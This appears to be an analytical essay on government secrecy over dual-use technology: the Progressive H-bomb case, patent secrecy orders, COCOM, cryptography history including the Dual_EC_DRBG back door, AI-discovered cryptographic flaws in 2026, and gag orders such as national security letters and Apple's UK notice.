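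In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. Two government weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Newspapers and magazines had also printed some of the ideas. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused. Warren held that an official mistake did not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them.

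Other newspapers then published the secret, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted more than six months.

The government probably helped to give the secret away by trying to suppress it, a possibility that Physics Today raises. Foreign readers of Morland's article could not have known whether an amateur had got the design right, but the lawsuit showed them that he largely had. It also made other journalists curious, and some of the newspaper articles that the magazine cited in June were about the case.

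It is harder to say whether keeping the secret had slowed any country before 1979. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test. But building one also required the industry he had described, so the small number doesn't show how much of the delay came from secrecy.

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the Constitution lets it treat a private person's own work as a secret. The only ruling on that question is a preliminary one by a single trial judge, and the law on restricted data remains in force. The case could also discourage editors from sending articles to the government for checking, since it was able to stop this one only because the magazine had done so.

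### How an invention becomes secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government a similar power over patent applications. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reviews hundreds of thousands of inventions a year before the public learns about them, according to Locke's *The Invention Secrecy Act*. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, if the office thinks that publishing a private invention might harm national security, it shows the application to the defence agencies. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated record. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office has to issue a secrecy order, even if it disagrees.

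A secrecy order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. An inventor who wilfully violates it faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, and can lose the patent application and any right to compensation. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of order. The first is meant to prevent unlawful exports while leaving the inventor as free as possible to use the technical data. The second applies to applications that contain classified information, and the third covers all other cases.

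An order lasts for one year, but the patent office must renew it whenever the defence agency that requested it says that the national interest still requires it. An inventor can petition the patent office to lift or loosen an order. The office forwards the petition to the same agency, which decides whether to keep the order. The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but the Act provides no appeal to a court against the order itself. Petitions sometimes work. *Patent Secrecy Orders Lifted on Rocket Propellants*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Florida company that persuaded the government to lift orders on two of its propellants. But the patent office expects only about five petitions a year to rescind an order, though thousands of orders are in force.

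Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*, a reprint of a 2016 Bloomberg article, calls proving the loss a Catch-22, because an invention nobody may see has no market, and without one it is very hard to show what the invention would have earned.

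### More than 6,500 orders

The table shows secrecy orders by US government fiscal year, which ends in September. The figures to 2024 are USPTO data reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. For 2025, the number of orders in force and the number imposed on private inventors come from *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026). The other two 2025 figures come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page evidently updated since then. They are consistent with the totals from the other two sources.

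| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

Private inventors received about 18% of the new orders in 2025 and 12% over the six years. Most orders apply to inventions from government laboratories or contractors, which Federation of American Scientists (2016) describes as the government "silencing itself". The Navy and Air Force requested nearly 80% of the unusually large number of new orders in 2024.

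Agencies must reaffirm every secrecy order each year, yet they rarely lift one. At the 2025 rate of 30 a year, lifting the orders now in force would take more than two centuries. An annual review does little to limit secrecy when the agency that wanted the order conducts the review alone and pays nothing to keep it in force.

We can't tell from the figures whether the orders were justified. Aftergood, quoted in Patently-O's *US Government Secrecy Orders* (2014), points out that the figures don't show whether an order was valid, whether anyone challenged it or what harm it did. It is also hard to know whether the inventions stayed secret, since a foreign army that had copied or reinvented one would have no reason to reveal it.

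Aftergood told Bloomberg that most of the inventions the government releases are fairly mundane. If so, the orders probably haven't held back American technology much, but hiding mundane inventions can't have slowed rivals much either. The inventions still secret may be more important, because agencies presumably release the least sensitive ones first.

### An order the government reversed

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two inventors from Michigan, applied for a patent in July 2007. *Complaint and Jury Demand* (Damnjanovic and Damnjanovic, 2014) describes what followed. The patent office issued a secrecy order in January 2009 at the Air Force's request. In November 2011 it told them that their claims were allowable but that it would still withhold the patent. They asked for compensation in 2012. The patent office issued a second order in November 2013, and the government rejected their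 compensation claim in full in March 2014.

They sued in May 2014, arguing that the Act violated their freedom of speech and deprived them of property without due process, because it required them to prove their losses while forbidding them to speak to potential customers. By September 2015 the government had lifted both orders, and the court dismissed the constitutional claim because the harm was in the past. That December the government paid them $63,000 to end the case. The Bloomberg article describes this as a rare instance of the government paying private inventors for a secret application.

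The couple regained their freedom to speak after more than six years, and the Act stayed in force without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. The government had also avoided a final ruling on restricted data by dropping its case against *The Progressive*. A government can keep a legally doubtful power for a long time by giving up individual restrictions when people challenge them.

### An export committee without a nameplate

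From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of goods to embargo and to rule weekly on requests for exceptions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published in 1979, calls it doubtful that the members ever put their founding agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to obey COCOM's decisions. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984) reported that COCOM's headquarters had no nameplate and no entry in the Paris phone directory.

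COCOM did not publish its lists, but anyone could work out most of their contents because some members published almost identical national lists. The American list distinguished items the allies controlled together from those the United States controlled alone, so a reader only had to cross out the second group. Soviet buyers could do this as easily as Western exporters, so hiding the lists can't have slowed the Soviet Union. The embargo itself may have slowed it, but according to the 1979 chapter, secrecy made COCOM's effectiveness hard to assess.

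Enforcement was a bigger weakness. In 1982, Japanese and Norwegian companies shipped eight precision milling machines to the Soviet Union, which could use them to make quieter submarine propellers, according to *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*.

The members were better at hiding their debates. The 1979 chapter reports a suggestion that publicity might have forced some governments to leave, because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws. On that account, the members were hiding the arrangement from their own voters and courts as much as from Moscow. A supporter of the embargo could still defend the secrecy, since without it there might have been no common controls.

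An exporter could at least read its own country's list and ask its government to seek an exception. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. About half the requests came from the United States, the member with the strictest controls. But approval had to be unanimous, so an official from another country could block a sale, and the exporter could not read the debate.

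The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, publishes its guidelines and its lists of controlled equipment but keeps its deliberations confidential. A country that wants a bomb can learn from the lists which equipment matters, but suppliers accept this because exporters can't follow rules they can't read. If a national authority refuses a company a licence, the company can compare the decision with a published standard, though it can't see the group's deliberations. Since suppliers publish their rules for nuclear equipment, it is hard to argue that publishing rules is too dangerous in principle.

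### How AI models differ

The FAS told Judge Warren in 1979 that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Shevlane and Dafoe later made the comparison with AI research and found that it holds only partly, because defenders can use much of what AI researchers publish. Three further differences limit how far lessons from these older controls apply to AI models.

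Private companies own the frontier models. Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government paid for, and the government can usually count on its own laboratories to keep quiet. An AI developer has investors, foreign employees and competitors, and it bears the cost of a control it did not ask for. Although it can spend far more on lawyers than the Damnjanovics could, its position is closer to theirs than to a weapons laboratory's.

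Many people also use these models. An invention under a secrecy order has no customers to miss it, whereas Fable 5's users missed the model in June. Having customers also removes the Catch-22 over compensation, because a developer can show what it lost. A model that the government stops before release is much more like a secret invention.

Finally, a trained model is easy to copy. Warren could believe that secrecy gained time because a country that learned the design of the hydrogen bomb still had to build the industry to make one. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. Knowing how to train a frontier model is more like knowing a bomb's design, because it is of limited use without a very large number of chips. Secrecy about training methods might therefore delay a rival, but secrecy about weights gains almost nothing once they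 have leaked.

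## What does the long secrecy over cryptography show?

Secrecy about cryptography has protected the public in some cases and exposed it in others, and outsiders usually could not tell which was happening. Researchers outside government rediscovered much of what intelligence agencies were hiding, sometimes within a few years. In December 2026, US officials urged faster replacement of existing encryption without describing the flaws AI companies had found in it, so the public again had to decide how far to trust the officials.

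Encryption scrambles data with a mathematical procedure, called a cipher, and a secret number, called a key. Without the right key, the scrambled data should be useless to anyone who intercepts it.

Cryptography is the nearest historical parallel to AI models because it is a dual-use technology and consists entirely of information. The same cipher can protect a hospital's records or a hostile army's orders, and anyone with a copy of it can run it on an ordinary computer. The parallel isn't exact, because training a frontier model is very expensive, while a mathematician working alone may find a new cipher or break an old one.

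### A discovery made twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key by some safe route, such as a courier. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that they might not need to. In his scheme, now called public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key for scrambling messages and keeps private a second key that unscrambles them. Ellis had no mathematics that would do this, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found some in 1973, using the fact that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

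GCHQ told the NSA but not the public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976, with a method much like Williamson's, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially Cocks's method a year later. GCHQ acknowledged the earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The agency's lead lasted two to six years, depending on the step, and the agency seems to have made little use of it. Ellis still defended the secrecy in an essay that GCHQ later released, arguing that cryptography, unlike other sciences, is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. That is true for an agency that reads other people's messages. But public-key cryptography now secures most online shopping and banking, and those uses would have come later if academics had not discovered it independently.

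### A secret that strengthened a standard

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for a cipher that businesses could use. IBM submitted one, the NSA examined it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

Critics were suspicious of two parts of the cipher. The first was the key, which was only 56 bits long. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try all of the roughly 72 quadrillion possible keys in about a day. The second was a set of eight tables central to the cipher, called S-boxes, which replace one group of bits with another. IBM and the NSA would not explain how the designers had chosen the numbers in the tables, and some academics feared a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

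Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher scramble many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the scrambled versions of each pair. Differences that appear more often than expected by chance reveal information about the key. The attack worked well against several other ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES.

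Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994. His team knew of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design principles secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

The suspicion about the tables was wrong. The NSA's involvement had made the cipher stronger, and silence kept a powerful attack from criminals and less capable foreign services for about 16 years. But the silence also harmed the Japanese engineers who published a cipher called FEAL in 1987. They did not know about the attack, differential cryptanalysis, which soon broke their cipher.

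The suspicion about the key was right. A declassified NSA history records that the agency pressed for a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. So the NSA had helped to strengthen one part of the standard and weaken another, and a bank that adopted DES in 1977 had no way to know which part the agency had strengthened and which it had weakened.

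### Asking researchers to show their papers first

As academic cryptography grew, the NSA looked for ways to slow its publication. In 1978 the government put an invention secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after a public outcry. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse to make. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented.

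Some researchers sent in papers and others declined on principle. The public record of how many took part is patchy. The system did not stop the field from growing, and it faded without anyone formally ending it. It failed in one well-documented case. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The NSA objected and Xerox withheld the paper, but John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, got a copy and posted it online.

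This review resembles the voluntary framework for AI models, but the NSA is in a better position now. In the 1980s it faced hundreds of academics in many countries, most of whom needed nothing from it. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and the government has several ways to penalize those that refuse.

### A standard with a suspected back door

Computers make keys with random number generators, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted.

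The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. It also keeps a secret number, s. At each step it outputs most of the digits of the x-coordinate of sQ, then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. From a single output, that person can recover sQ by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying by d then gives

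d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which contains the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which of the guesses was correct, and from then on the person can predict everything the generator produces. Nobody else can feasibly calculate d from P and Q.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference in 2007 that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by NIST, could contain a back door. They could not show that anyone had kept d, the secret number needed to use it. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the back door existed. NIST advised against using the generator that September and dropped it from its draft guidance the following April. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products.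 RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. The NSA has not confirmed that it put in a back door, but its former research director, Michael Wertheimer, later called its continued support for the generator after 2007 regrettable.

A back door built for one agency can also serve someone else. Juniper Networks, an American company, used the generator in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2012 intruders broke into Juniper's code and replaced that value with theirs, which let them decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper did not announce the intrusion until December 2015.

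In 2006, anyone who remembered DES had reason to trust the NSA. DES and Dual_EC_DRBG both contained numbers that the agency had influenced and would not explain, and the suspicious numbers in DES had turned out to make the cipher stronger. The two cases differ in what an honest explanation would have revealed. IBM could not justify the DES tables without describing an attack that worked on other ciphers. The NSA could have shown that Dual_EC_DRBG had no backdoor by generating the point Q through a public random procedure, which would have revealed nothing to an adversary. After the danger became public in 2007, the agency's failure to do this was a good reason to avoid the generator. Asking what an explanation would reveal would not have helped outsiders judge DES in 1977, because they did not know there was an attack to keep secret.

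### Encryption software in court

The US government also restricted encryption openly. In the early 1990s it listed strong encryption software as a munition that needed an export licence, and it treated posting a program on the internet as an export. Companies could generally sell only weakened versions abroad.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment does not let officials require a licence to publish it. A trial judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco, by two votes to one. The panel objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and provided no prompt review by a judge. The court then withdrew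 the decision so that more judges could rehear the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing source code but not the same code in electronic form. The trial court ruled against him, but in April 2000 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do, and that national security might outweigh the interest in free speech.

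By then the government had given up most of the controls. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and let people post publicly available source code if they notified officials. The larger panel never reheard *Bernstein v. United States*, and the case ended in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. As with the hydrogen bomb article and the Damnjanovics' patent, the government avoided a final ruling by withdrawing the restriction.

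The controls did lasting damage to the people they were meant to protect. Many websites and browsers kept supporting the weakened "export" encryption long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick them into using it and then break the key within hours.

It is not clear how much these cases would help an AI developer. The judges relied on the fact that people read source code, and nobody can read a model's weights that way. A paper that explains a flaw in a cipher is much more obviously speech, so Bernstein's argument would apply directly to a rule requiring researchers to get the NSA's approval before publishing one.

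### The attacks that Anthropic published

AI models started to find new attacks on ciphers in 2026, and at first their developers published the attacks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither affected any system in use.

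On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several new encryption standards. NIST designed these standards to withstand quantum computers, future machines that could break much of today's public-key cryptography. One paper described a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the others supported the security of some lattice systems. According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic had shown the results to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them.

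The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* concluded that the attack does not break NIST's standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to the new encryption. NIST (2026) also said it remained confident in the standards. Readers who doubt the panel or NIST can check the proofs themselves, which they can't do for the other discoveries officials announced the same week.

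### The flaws that nobody has described

Neither the agencies' announcement on December 2 nor the British confirmation a day later identified who had found the flaws. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect NIST's new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

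The companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The problem was therefore a deep secret for months and became a shallow one on December 2. Two companies made similar discoveries independently, as GCHQ and the Stanford and MIT researchers had, which suggests that others will too.

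Accounts of how serious the flaws are differ somewhat. The White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency (CISA) officially assess that there is no immediate and widespread threat. VandeHei writes that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, was "broken". Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use that word differently from other people. They may call a cipher broken once an attack is faster than trying every key, even if nobody could carry it out in practice, so all three accounts could be true.

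### Who knows, and who decided

Anthropic and OpenAI know their own methods, and they told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, has said his company received a briefing. Soghoian, a longtime critic of government surveillance, understands that the outside experts who know the details have sworn secrecy and would lose access if they spoke.

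NIST, the civilian agency that sets the standards, has revealed less than the spy agency, though it is unclear how much it has told the public about its own standards. In a statement on December 3, NIST expressed confidence after assessing results "reported by Anthropic", which Soghoian takes to mean the lattice papers. It did not say whether older NIST standards such as P-256 are affected.

No published order explains who decided to withhold the details. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. When journalists asked Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's technology chief, why the details were secret, he said the question was for the NSA. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government has chosen to decide "who sees what when", and that it was right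 to do so. The companies seem to have agreed to the secrecy, but by Altman's account the government made the final decision.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the flaws and was using them. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which suggests it didn't, but he heard about it from the NSA and may know only what the agency told him. The history of differential cryptanalysis shows that an attack can be known in secret long before it becomes public. Soghoian adds that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under which officials decide whether to disclose a software flaw, probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, the NSA could keep such an attack secret without having to justify the decision to any other agency.

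### What officials told people to do

The NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. Matishak and Martin report that it also told operators to find and remove several kinds of encryption that the government has not approved for those systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies commonly use. Operators who cannot upgrade immediately can use larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA (the method the MIT researchers published) with 3,072-bit keys. The NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken the algorithms it wants removed.

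NIST told all organisations to accelerate their plans, starting with their most critical systems. Eight large technology companies endorsed the government's call. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a cryptography researcher called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Whitehouse said ordinary people should not worry about their bank accounts, and that reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the new encryption without any effort from users.

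The official deadlines did not change at first. Britain still wants its highest-priority systems migrated by the end of 2030, and a US executive order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the flaws are, have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. An organisation deciding how fast to migrate might learn more from the companies' new schedule than from any official statement.

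Cryptographers also searched the guidance for clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which algorithms it flags and inferred that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Foreign intelligence services can make the same inference. The announcement caused alarm, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply because the currency relies on elliptic curves. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could cost more than a planned one and take down important systems.

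The case for withholding the method is still good, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years and a published attack would be usable that whole time. Secrecy does less to protect messages already sent. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, and no upgrade will protect what they already have. Unlike with Dual_EC_DRBG, people can follow the NSA's advice without trusting what it says about the flaws, because the new standards are public and cryptographers around the world have spent years attacking them.

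### A pause in the research

Officials reportedly asked companies to stop looking for more results, which goes further than withholding them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed people in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. On December 8 the NSA pushed back on these reports, saying it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

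Reuters's sources said that the NSA was also considering lasting rules. AI industry researchers would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would get a first look at significant findings, and companies would have to limit what customers could do with their models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Giving the agency a first look would revive the review of the 1980s, but requiring clearances would be new and much harsher. One source said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

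Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' findings, VandeHei reports. If so, a discovery made in a poorly secured laboratory might help China more than no discovery at all. Soghoian, quoted by Reuters, answers that foreign companies will do the research anyway and that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. By those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead. This calculation is rough, because a lead in general ability may not be the same as a lead in code-breaking. Still, a long pause makes sense only if the laboratories use the time to improve their security.

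Customers now face limits too. Anthropic said on December 8 that it was restricting its Claude models to prevent them from breaking cryptography, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic restricts Claude's cryptography work as concerns mount over AI's rapid development* (2026). It and OpenAI had already announced stronger safeguards against new attacks on widely used encryption. Depending on what the companies block, these limits could also hinder independent researchers who test proposed ciphers before anyone relies on them. Anthropic found the weakness in HAWK through this kind of testing.

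VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He gives no model names, dates or sources. He may mean only the two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6, whose troubles in June were public. If there are others, officials have stopped models that the public never heard of, even though Executive Order 14409 gives them no power to refuse a release.

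## What happens when companies are forbidden to reveal an order?

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have agreed to keep quiet about the cryptographic flaws they found, but other companies have been ordered to keep quiet. A company under a gag order must obey the underlying order without revealing it and, if it objects, argue at least part of its case in secret. US and British courts have accepted limited gags but resisted indefinite ones and hearings whose existence is kept secret. In US reviews of foreign investment, by contrast, the law mainly restricts what the government can disclose, and the companies may usually talk.

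### The FBI's letters

A national security letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI can send to a phone or internet company, a bank or a credit agency without a judge's approval. The FBI can use a letter to a phone company to learn who holds an account and which numbers they called, but not what they said. Since the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, a senior FBI official has only had to certify that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or spying. Before that, the FBI needed specific facts linking the records to a foreign power or its agent. The Justice Department's inspector general counted about 8,500 requests in 2000 and more than 39,000 in 2003.

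The gag was originally automatic and had no end date. The law did not even say that a recipient could consult a lawyer.

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in February 2004 and sued as John Doe. A federal judge ruled the law unconstitutional that September. In 2006 Congress let recipients ask a court to lift the gag, but judges had to accept the FBI's word about the danger unless the FBI had acted in bad faith. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York struck down that restriction. The court also held that if a recipient objects to a gag, the government has to go to court and give a good reason to expect harm.

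The FBI gave up its demand for Merrill's records in 2006 but kept the gag. He couldn't reveal that he was Doe until 2010, or what the FBI had wanted until late 2015. The FBI had demanded records that included a customer's web browsing history and online purchases. The gag had therefore hidden how broadly the FBI read the statute, as well as whom it was investigating.

Gag orders also kept informed people out of a public debate. Four Connecticut librarians who had challenged a national security letter in 2005 had to stay silent while Congress debated whether to renew the PATRIOT Act. The government stopped trying to silence them in April 2006, a few weeks after President Bush signed the renewal.

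The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote much of the 2008 ruling into law. If a company objects to a gag, the government now has 30 days to ask a court to uphold it. The Act also required regular reviews, and under the procedures that followed, the FBI reconsiders a gag three years after opening the investigation and again when closing it. The FBI lifts the gag unless the legal grounds for it still exist. In 2017 the federal appeals court in San Francisco applied the strictest constitutional test to the amended law and upheld it, partly because judges could require the government to keep justifying a gag.

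If an investigation stays open for ten years, the procedures require no review of the gag between the third year and the tenth. If the FBI keeps the gag when it closes the case, the procedures require no further review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which obtained records of the reviews, reported in 2019 that the FBI had kept the great majority of the gags it reconsidered.

### Ranges instead of numbers

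The 2015 Act lets companies publish how many national security demands they receive, but only in ranges. The demands include national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A company can choose one of four formats:

| Reporting period | Width of range | Lowest range | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1,000 | 0–999 | Letters and types of surveillance order separately, in the most detail |
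| Six months | 500 | 0–499 | Letters and types of surveillance order separately, in less detail |
| Six months | 250 | 0–249 | All demands together |
| One year | 100 | 0–99 | All demands together |

The lowest range in every format starts at zero, so a company that has received one demand can't use it to show that it has received any. In the third format, a company with 3 demands and a company with 240 publish the same range.

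In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft of a report it wanted to publish, giving the exact number of national security requests it had received in the second half of 2013. The FBI replied that the figures were classified. Twitter sued that October and lost, first in the trial court in 2020 and then on appeal in 2023. The appeals court, which had read classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see, accepted that exact numbers could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, when the figures were ten years old.

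That argument is strongest for a small service. If an email provider with 300 customers reports one demand after years of none, a spy among the 300 has good reason to leave. Twitter had hundreds of millions of users, so one total could not have identified anyone. The government was concerned that adversaries could compare platforms, follow changes over time, and move to whichever service seemed safest. This is plausible for current figures, but it is harder to see how anyone could have used a 2013 count in 2024.

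The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the exact number of national security letters the FBI issues, which was 19,212 in 2013 and 12,150 in 2016. The public can therefore see whether the FBI is using the power more often, but not which companies receive the most letters.

### How a British notice works

A British technical capability notice orders a company to keep its systems able to provide data when officials present a warrant or other authorisation, but it is not itself a demand for data. Like a control on an AI model's safeguards, it regulates how a product works.

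Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister, in practice the home secretary, must consult the company before giving it a notice. She must consider the likely benefits, the cost and whether the company can technically comply. The notice lapses after two years unless she renews it or adds requirements. The company and its staff must not disclose the "existence or contents" of the notice without her permission, and she can ask a civil court to enforce their silence.

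The government's *Notices regime code of practice* explains the other safeguards. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the notice in advance. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can take the matter to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose refusal is final. A company that objects can ask for a review, which must finish within 180 days unless everyone involved agrees to extend it. During the review, the company doesn't have to build anything new, but it must not reduce its ability to help the authorities.

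The code's reason for secrecy is that criminals might switch to another company if they knew what the police could obtain from this one. But Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls a 2018 essay in which technical officials at GCHQ argued that criminals would not simply switch services. The officials also expected the details of any such scheme to become public anyway. Their view weakens the case for hiding that a widely used service is under a notice, though criminals could still learn something from the technical details.

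Published figures give little sense of how common the notices are. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023 across all investigatory powers, but that total doesn't show how many companies are under notice. Even an exact count would reveal little about how many people are affected, because a single notice could affect millions.

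### A feature that vanished in one country

On February 7, 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the home secretary had served a notice on Apple in January. According to the summary in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the article described a demand for a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material and predicted that Apple would stop offering encrypted storage in Britain rather than break its promises to users.

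The dispute was about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' iCloud data, so it can unlock the data if it receives a warrant. When a customer turns the setting on, the keys to most of the data stay on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read that data.

Two weeks after the article, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users would have to turn it off. It did not explain why. The Record points out that if a notice was the reason, the law would have forbidden Apple to say so. But Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that the setting remained available everywhere else. A technical fault would probably not have affected only Britain, and the *Post* had predicted that Apple would withdraw the setting there.

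News of the notice had already leaked, but the withdrawal gave the public a way to check the anonymously sourced story. A gag order can hide a change in a product only if the company deceives its users. Apple could have kept the notice better hidden by weakening a security feature while still advertising it, but that would have been much worse for its customers.

The withdrawal may not have satisfied the notice. Martin writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied, at least in Britain. According to the *Post*, the government also wanted access to data in other countries, which removing a setting from British accounts would not provide.

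### A hearing the government wanted to hide

Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep the case's existence, subject and parties secret. On March 5, 2025, it asked the tribunal not to list the upcoming hearing at all.

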